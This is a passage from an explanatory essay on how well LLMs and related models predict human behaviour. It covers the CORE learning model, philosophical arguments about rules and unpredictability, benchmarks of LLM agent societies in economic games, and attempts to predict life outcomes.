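CORE fades the old memory slightly, then uses it to make a prediction for the current key. The prediction error *v*ₜ is the difference between the input and this prediction. CORE stores part of that error under the key, so it learns most from what it did not predict. The notation "diag" means that each feature has its own rate of forgetting or learning.

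Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.8, and the key is 1. A forgetting factor of 0.9 reduces the memory to 0.72. If the input is 0, the error is −0.72, and a learning rate of 0.5 brings the memory down to 0.36. Without forgetting, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, as under the textbook rule of moving an estimate halfway towards each new payoff. In CORE, the input is a list of 128 numbers, and six layers of memory each pass their results to the next.

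CORE's equations come from psychology, but the weights that turn an input into a key, a forgetting factor or a learning rate come from fitting the model to about 7 million choices. In these equations, forgetting depends on context, and the learned weights determine which contexts make CORE forget. Binz and Schulz accept that the model's computations are not interpretable. CORE is a theory of the form learning takes, but nobody can read from it a rule for what people do in a given situation.

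The test used 597,873 choices from 2,900 sessions kept out of training. The table converts each model's score into the probability it typically gave to the choice a person made.

| Model | Typical probability of the human choice |
|---|---|
| CORE | 64.5% |
| CORE, storing inputs instead of prediction errors | 64.0% |
| CORE without forgetting | 63.0% |
| CORE with one layer instead of six | 54.6% |
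| Transformer (the usual design for LLMs) with matching dimensions | 57.7% |
| Centaur | 52.2% |

Storing prediction errors adds only half a percentage point here, although it is one of the best-known ideas in the psychology of learning. Stacking several layers, a standard feature of neural networks, adds far more. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Transformer also had six layers and did worse.

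The comparison with Centaur favours CORE, which had trained on other sessions from all 62 studies in the test. Centaur had trained only on Psych-101, which lacks some of those studies and uses a different transcript format. Binz and Schulz held out sessions rather than whole experiments, so they tested predictions about new people in familiar experiments. Such a test requires little scale, as Oh and Gobet's small models also suggest. The result doesn't show that CORE could predict behaviour in an experiment it had never seen. Centaur's gain on new tasks is better evidence of that kind of generalisation.

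Binz and Schulz also had CORE generate whole sessions by itself and checked whether the results showed effects the original studies had reported. They included only effects they could reproduce from the original human data.

| Area | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from reward | 10 of 11 |
| Risk and delay | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
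| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |
| All | 50 of 67 |

This is a harder test than predicting the next choice. CORE did well on it in experiments where people learn from feedback, and worst on language and social judgement. Twelve effects is a small sample, and three of the five it missed concern the meaning of compound words or the grammar of sentences. The other two were a change in people's moral judgements when a dilemma is reworded and a shift in consumers' preferences when a worse third product is on offer.

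Binz and Schulz suggest that these tasks rely on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, which CORE never had. The payoffs in a slot-machine task give participants nearly everything they need to know, but a moral dilemma is only a few sentences long, and participants already know what it means to let somebody die. Likewise, somebody offered 1 dollar out of 20 can feel insulted without learning from earlier rounds. Ordinary text is full of such knowledge, so it would teach a model more efficiently than additional transcripts of button presses. General text may therefore matter most for social situations that people face only once, where no earlier choices show how they will respond.

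## Whether social life has fixed rules to find

More data and better theories can recover the rules of social behaviour only if stable rules exist. People who hold the fourth view doubt that they do, and their best arguments come from philosophy and economics and are older than LLMs. Some of these arguments apply to rules of any kind, including the laws of physics, while others apply only to people, who can learn how they have been described and then act differently. Either kind of argument, if correct, might show that prediction is impossible or only that it has limits.

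### Rules that fit the same past

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

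The same problem arises in the dictator game. People may be self-interested but fair, or they may be so only until 2030 and entirely selfish afterwards. Both rules predict the same offers until 2030, so offers made before then cannot show which rule is correct.

The second rule looks more complicated in English because it mentions a date. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green), speakers would need the date to define "green". The compression argument relies on a preference for short descriptions, but which description is shorter depends on the language.

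Goodman's answer was that we should generalise using the words that people have used successfully in past predictions. An LLM gets these words from its training text, so it will extend "fair" to new cases rather than "fair until 2030". Goodman's problem shows that data alone never determine a prediction. It doesn't show that prediction is impossible, because the problem also applies to emeralds and planets, which people predict very well.

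The problem becomes practical when two familiar descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose friends usually share favours evenly and usually pay for purchases according to use. If one of them starts charging the others for lifts to work, both descriptions have been accurate in the past, but that doesn't determine which one people will apply.

### What a rule requires next

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The pupil insists that this continues the series in the same way. In 1982, Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle by defining "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past calculations agree with both plus and quus. Kripke asked what fact about that person makes 125, and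 not 5, the answer their rule requires for 68 and 57.

Writing the rule out more fully doesn't help. If the person says that adding means counting two heaps together, the word "counting" has also been used only finitely many times, and strange interpretations of it fit all those uses. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, somebody follows the rule for addition if their answers agree with the ones their community accepts.

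Goodman's puzzle is about which pattern will continue, whereas Kripke's is about what a rule means in a case nobody has decided yet. For example, an LLM has to fill in from its training text what "be self-interested but fair" requires in a common pool.

This limits how much a written rule can contain, but prediction is still easy where people have learned to apply a rule in the same way. Almost everyone agrees on the answer to 68 plus 57, for example. When people disagree about what would be fair, studying the rule more closely won't show what they will do, and the best available prediction is a range of answers with their frequencies.

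Children learn to queue and take turns from a limited number of examples, and then behave much as others do in queues they have never seen. So a finite record can be enough for some learners. But when a child gets it wrong, other people in the queue also complain. An LLM that mispredicts a new custom gets no correction until somebody collects data on that custom and retrains the model.

### Generalisations that lack the force of laws

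In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, and that attempts to explain them scientifically are therefore "bound to fail".

MacIntyre's later book *After Virtue* compares well-regarded findings in social science with the laws that relate the pressure, temperature and volume of a gas. One of the findings is that revolutions occur when a period of rising expectations ends in disappointment. Another is that crime increases with the height of a residential building up to thirteen floors and then levels off. MacIntyre points out three differences from the gas laws:

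- Social scientists keep such findings even though they know of counterexamples, such as the Russian revolution of 1917.
- Nobody can state the conditions under which the findings hold. Physicists know that the gas laws fail at very low temperatures and very high pressures, and can say how low and how high.
- The findings don't tell us what would happen in cases that nobody has observed.

Calling the findings probabilistic doesn't remove these differences, because the probabilistic laws of physics also have a definite scope.

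The third difference matters most for a new situation, and MacIntyre offers reasons to expect it to be permanent. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of his book, lists four sources of unpredictability: new ideas, decisions that people have not yet made, the game-like character of social life, and pure chance.

The argument about new ideas comes from Karl Popper. Somebody in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and so has already invented it. This makes it impossible in principle to predict a radically new idea in detail before anyone has had it. But people can predict that somebody will find a faster way to move heavy loads without saying how. They can also predict how others will react to an invention once somebody has described it.

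MacIntyre tries to strengthen the argument with Alonzo Church's theorem that no program can decide, for every statement in a rich enough branch of mathematics, whether it has a proof. He infers that no program could predict which theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because a program could correctly name some of those theorems without being able to decide every case.

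The other three sources limit how far and how precisely one can predict. I cannot predict a choice that I have yet to make, but somebody else might. MacIntyre replies that this observer also has choices yet to make, some of which will affect mine. That reply is good for a business rival but weak for a researcher who collects my answer and never meets me. In games, people have reasons to mislead anyone trying to predict them, yet their choices in the 11–20 game still followed a recognisable pattern.

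MacIntyre also accepts that much of social life is predictable, including what people schedule and statistical regularities such as the number of colds each winter. On this account, social science at its best produces something like proverbs, which hold for the most part, although nobody can say exactly when. An LLM might be a good tool for applying proverbs, because it can judge from the details of a case which one fits. But a person facing an unfamiliar situation needs to know whether the proverb still holds there, and its past successes don't show that.

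Philosophers disagreed with MacIntyre at once. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected the position because it would mean that there could never be a social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but thought unpredictability was a symptom of the fact that many human events consist partly of how the people involved understand themselves. For example, a dinner is a reconciliation only if the diners take it as one, and they may change their minds during the meal.

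Lee McIntyre, a different philosopher from MacIntyre, argues that natural scientists face these obstacles too. They also study complicated systems, and they make progress by redescribing them until they find a law. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) likewise defends natural science as a guide for social science, but suggests that people have somewhat misunderstood how natural science explains things. Roberts argues that there are no laws of social science, but that this doesn't make it unscientific, because finding laws is not essential to science.

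Roberts's position fits the experiments with LLMs best. A model that predicts most new games of one kind is useful even if it isn't a law, as long as someone has tested where it stops working.

### People who change when others classify them

In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) describes how studying people can change them, which he calls the *looping effect*. Scientists classify some people, those people respond to the classification, and their response changes what the classification has to describe.

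His simplest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases attracted attention, and some psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More and more unhappy people then showed its symptoms. At first they had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists began trying to bring out more, and having many personalities became a standard symptom. Later, psychiatrists renamed the condition and no longer expected patients to have fully distinct personalities, and patients stopped having them.

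Hacking stresses that a name alone doesn't do this. Clinics, conferences, television talk shows, expert theories and popular beliefs all played a part. He claims that in 1955 having multiple personalities was not a way in which people experienced themselves or dealt with family and employers, and that by 1985 it was. He doesn't need to decide whether the illness was real to make this claim.

An LLM trained only on text from before 1955 would have had little basis for predicting this behaviour. One trained on text up to 1985 might have predicted it well for a few years, then kept making the same predictions after patients' behaviour had changed. Hacking made a similar mistake. In 1986 he wrote confidently that there would never be bars for people with split personalities, but he visited one in 1991.

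The looping effect limits how long a prediction stays accurate, but some prediction is still possible. The effect can even make people more predictable for a time, as when early patients had the symptoms their doctors expected. Hacking sees no reason to think that any two cases will follow the same course, though he adds that "some generalizations are possible".

A published prediction can also change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose the number of people who visit a beach is 80 thousand minus 0.6 times the number in the official forecast. If the city forecasts 80 thousand, only 32 thousand come. If it forecasts 50 thousand, 50 thousand come, and the forecast is right even though everybody has read it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's response to it has no sudden jumps. If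 the response does jump, so that 80 thousand people come when the forecast is 40 thousand or less and nobody comes when it is higher, no public forecast can be right.

So people's reactions to predictions do not by themselves make prediction impossible. But finding the right number requires knowing how people react to forecasts, and records of their behaviour without forecasts do not contain that information.

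### Relations that shift when policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 about the statistical models governments used to choose policies. People base decisions partly on what they expect a government to do. If the government changes its policy, their expectations change, and so do the relations economists estimated under the old policy.

The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is normally 6 per cent and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expected. While people expect 2 per cent inflation, years with 4 per cent inflation will have 5 per cent unemployment. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 5 per cent by keeping inflation at 4 per cent. This works until people come to expect 4 per cent inflation, and then unemployment returns to 6 per cent.

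The Lucas critique rules out assuming that a relation will hold under a new policy without asking why it held before. It still allows predictions based on something that stays the same, such as how people form expectations. In the example, the relation between unemployment and *unexpected* inflation never changed. Small policy changes may also escape the critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the critique applies to its own method, but cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that the public would take a long time to notice a modest change. If so, predictions are still useful for small departures from the usual policy over a fairly short period.

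Manning and Horton argue that the critique applies less to LLM agents, "if at all". A conventional model has fixed formulas for how people behave, whereas an LLM can read a description of the new policy, reason about its implications and adapt its response. This is an advantage over a table of past offers, which contains nothing about a new right to refuse.

However, the model has to respond to the policy as people would, not just read it. The tests on changed games showed that an accurate description of people in one game could make predictions worse in another. Manning and Horton also predicted how people play a new game the first time, whereas Lucas was mainly concerned with what people do after they have had time to adjust.

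*LLM Economist* (2025) instead claims that its simulated society "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the society's rules can evolve along with its economy. The LLM agents in the simulation respond to taxes and periodically vote on who sets them. This makes the simulation more flexible, but it doesn't show that the agents react to a new tax as taxpayers would. If they don't, their votes will carry the error into the next set of rules.

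### Norms that people learn locally

Even if there are no universal rules of social behaviour, there may be local ones that a newcomer can learn. Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed this idea in 2024 as a theory of appropriateness. On their account, people usually choose an action by completing a pattern, as if asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, rather than by working out which action would have the best consequences. The answer depends on what their community encourages and discourages, so it varies between settings, is partly arbitrary and can change quickly.

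This is consistent with much of the fourth view's account of rules, but not with its claim that behaviour is unpredictable. No universal law of joking makes a joke fine at a party and shocking at a funeral, yet nearly every guest knows the difference. The theory also suggests why an LLM might learn such things, since it is trained to complete patterns.

A model that learned norms this way would need examples from the right community and the right time. This fits the earlier finding that general ability helped models predict opinion in Canada much more than in Pakistan. The theory's weakness is that it makes few predictions until the local norms are known, because almost any behaviour could be appropriate somewhere.

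### Simulated societies after the first round

If people constantly adjust to each other, simulations should have the most trouble reproducing how their behaviour develops. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. He had 12 openly available LLMs play social games, each in groups made up only of its own copies, and compared the results with published results for people. The table shows how many models came within a given margin of the human result. He fixed most of the margins in advance.

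| Behaviour | People | Models close to people |
|---|---|---|
| Payment into a common pool, first round | About 50% of one's money | 8 of 11 |
| Payment into a common pool, tenth round | About 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Offer when the other player may refuse | 40% of the total | 1 of 12 |
| Committed minority needed to overturn a convention | 21–25% of the group | 0 of 7 |

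The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because half is an obvious amount to contribute. Some models also contributed exactly the same amount in every run, which groups of people do not do.

After the first round, people usually pay in less and less as they notice others paying in little. Only one of the 11 LLMs showed this decline, while seven ended up paying in more than at the start. A simple program based on the theory that people match what others give cut its contributions from 48 to 7 per cent, much as people do. For this game, that simple rule predicted people's behaviour better than any of the LLMs.

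The option to punish others raises payments among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Someone using one of those four models to decide whether to introduce fines would have wrongly expected the fines to lower payments.

Some results depended on details that should not matter. In one model, listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes like this, which kept the information the same, had a clear effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona, had a clear effect in 56 of 111.

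Bin Tareaf also studied how conventions arise. Twenty-four agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names. In five models for which he kept early records, agents matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the names in a different order, they still settled on a common name, but took 75 to 129 meetings, up from 50, the minimum the test needed to detect a convention. Copies of one model already prefer the same names before they meet, so they need less negotiation than strangers do.

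### When the right answer changes

Another of Bin Tareaf's experiments is directly relevant to the claim that an LLM can adapt to a new policy by reading it. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. Normally, refusing leaves both with nothing, and people often refuse offers below about a third of the points. In the new version, a player who refuses gets 40 points, so a player who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40.

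Only one model put its limit there, refusing offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games. It was also the only one trained in step-by-step reasoning. Two models moved their limits part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Another, Qwen3-32B, began to refuse offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks more like the usual human limit than a response to the new rule. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

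This version had no human data, and some people would not choose the option that earned them more. A generous player might accept 37 so that the other could keep 63. But few people would take 10 points over 40 every time, so at least some of these models were not responding to the rule as people would.

All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off step-by-step reasoning where it was optional. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and the success of the one reasoning model suggests that many of them would handle the new payoff correctly. But they might not be good at predicting how people's payments decline over ten rounds, which depends less on working out the best move.

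### Situations that nobody has listed

These games still offer a fixed set of moves. Concordia, a simulation library from Google DeepMind, removes that restriction. Agents state in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and another LLM, acting as a game master, decides what happens. An agent haggling over fruit could offer a lower price, invite the seller to dinner or threaten to tell the neighbours.

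In a 2024 contest, researchers entered agents designed for varied social scenarios, including negotiations and collective action problems, and the organisers tested them on new ones. The organisers reported that the agents fell far short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially where success depended on persuading others or enforcing norms. The contest measured how well the agents achieved good outcomes, not how closely they resembled people, so a better score would not show that they predict people better. An LLM also decided the outcomes, and it may make the same mistakes as the agents about what would persuade someone, such as a fruit seller.

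Real events are a better test, because nobody has to write the list of possible outcomes into a game. The studies of unpublished survey experiments and of the 2026 Senate elections tested predictions this way, though messages and elections are both familiar kinds of event. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests predictions of government decisions. It gives a model the text of a policy and information from before the decision, then compares the model's predictions with labels collected afterwards. This test avoids leakage only for decisions made after the model's training cutoff.

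In this test, asking one model about all the parties together gave better forecasts than simulating the social process with a separate agent for each party, whether or not the agents could confer. Examples of similar earlier decisions and their results also helped more than detailed profiles of the people and organisations involved.

### When people accept an exception

Even a stable rule has exceptions that nobody has listed. Most people think you should wait your turn, but also that a cleaner may go to the front of the queue for a bathroom. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues tested whether LLMs could predict such judgements, using 148 short cases about three rules. The first two forbid jumping queues and interfering with other people's property. The third, which the researchers invented and set at a summer camp, forbids jumping into the pool with a splash, so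 as not to ruin nearby artwork or disturb an art class.

People's answers depended on the reason for the rule and on what was at stake. Only 5 per cent would let someone skip a queue because their flight left in three hours, but 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order first. Under the camp's rule, 70 per cent would excuse a child who jumped in to escape a bee.

Jin and colleagues tested InstructGPT, a leading LLM at the time, with and without a series of guiding questions. The questions covered the rule's purpose, who would gain or lose from breaking it, and whether the gain outweighed the loss. The scores below, out of 100, penalise both missed exceptions and wrongly allowed ones.

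| Rule | Random guessing | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jumping queues | 45 | 42 | 62 |
| No interfering with property | 58 | 70 | 71 |
| No splashing (invented) | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| All cases | 49 | 54 | 64 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from queues, which are the most familiar of the three. On the invented rule, the guided model did only slightly better than guessing. Always answering "no" would also have scored 71 on property, so neither version of the model showed much ability to predict when people allow exceptions there.

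Nearly all of the unguided model's mistakes were refusals to allow an exception that people would allow. In 79 per cent of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case. When the researchers asked separately about the purpose of a rule, its answers were about as good as chance. This is a serious failing because the purpose often decides whether an exception is acceptable. For example, if a rule against splashing is there to avoid disturbing an art class, the reason for it doesn't apply on a day with no class.

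These results come from a 2022 model and are little evidence of how current ones perform. Later models are far more accurate about ordinary norms, as the 2025 study of 555 everyday scenarios showed, but that study did not test whether an unusual reason might excuse inappropriate behaviour. A good test of a current model would use newly invented rules, like Jin and colleagues' rule about the pool, and human judgements collected after the model's training had ended.

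### Predicting how lives turn out

Much of a person's life happens in situations that no researcher listed in advance. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families were doing when the child was 15. They had nearly 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 American families, from the child's birth to age nine. Each team built its model using the outcomes of some families, and the organisers tested it on other families.

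The best models accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, but only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, accounting for 20 per cent of the variation reduces the typical error by about 11 per cent (√0.8 is 0.89), and accounting for 5 per cent reduces it by less than 3 per cent. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best models.

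This was an early sign that a detailed record of a person doesn't guarantee good predictions. It is weaker evidence that lives are unpredictable in principle, because four thousand families are few for so many variables and the surveys could have missed things that mattered. In 2024 some of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They distinguished error caused by too little data to learn a pattern from error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. More families would reduce the first kind, but reducing the second would require measuring something new, and part of it may come from events that happen after the prediction is made.

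Researchers have since used far larger records. Life2vec, a model published in 2023, is built like an LLM but processes sequences of life events, such as jobs, changes of income and diagnoses, from Danish registers covering about six million people. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years. On a sample adjusted to contain equal numbers of deaths and survivors, it was right about 78 per cent of the time and did better than earlier methods.

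That accuracy would mean less in an ordinary population, where few people of that age die. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people will die and the model is right about 78 per cent of each group. It will correctly predict 78 deaths, but it will also predict death for 2,178 people who survive, so only about 3 per cent of its warnings will be correct. Early death also has medical causes that show up in the registers years beforehand. But an eviction may depend on whether a landlord decides to sell or a cousin lends the rent, and even a register of six million people would not record either event before it happened.
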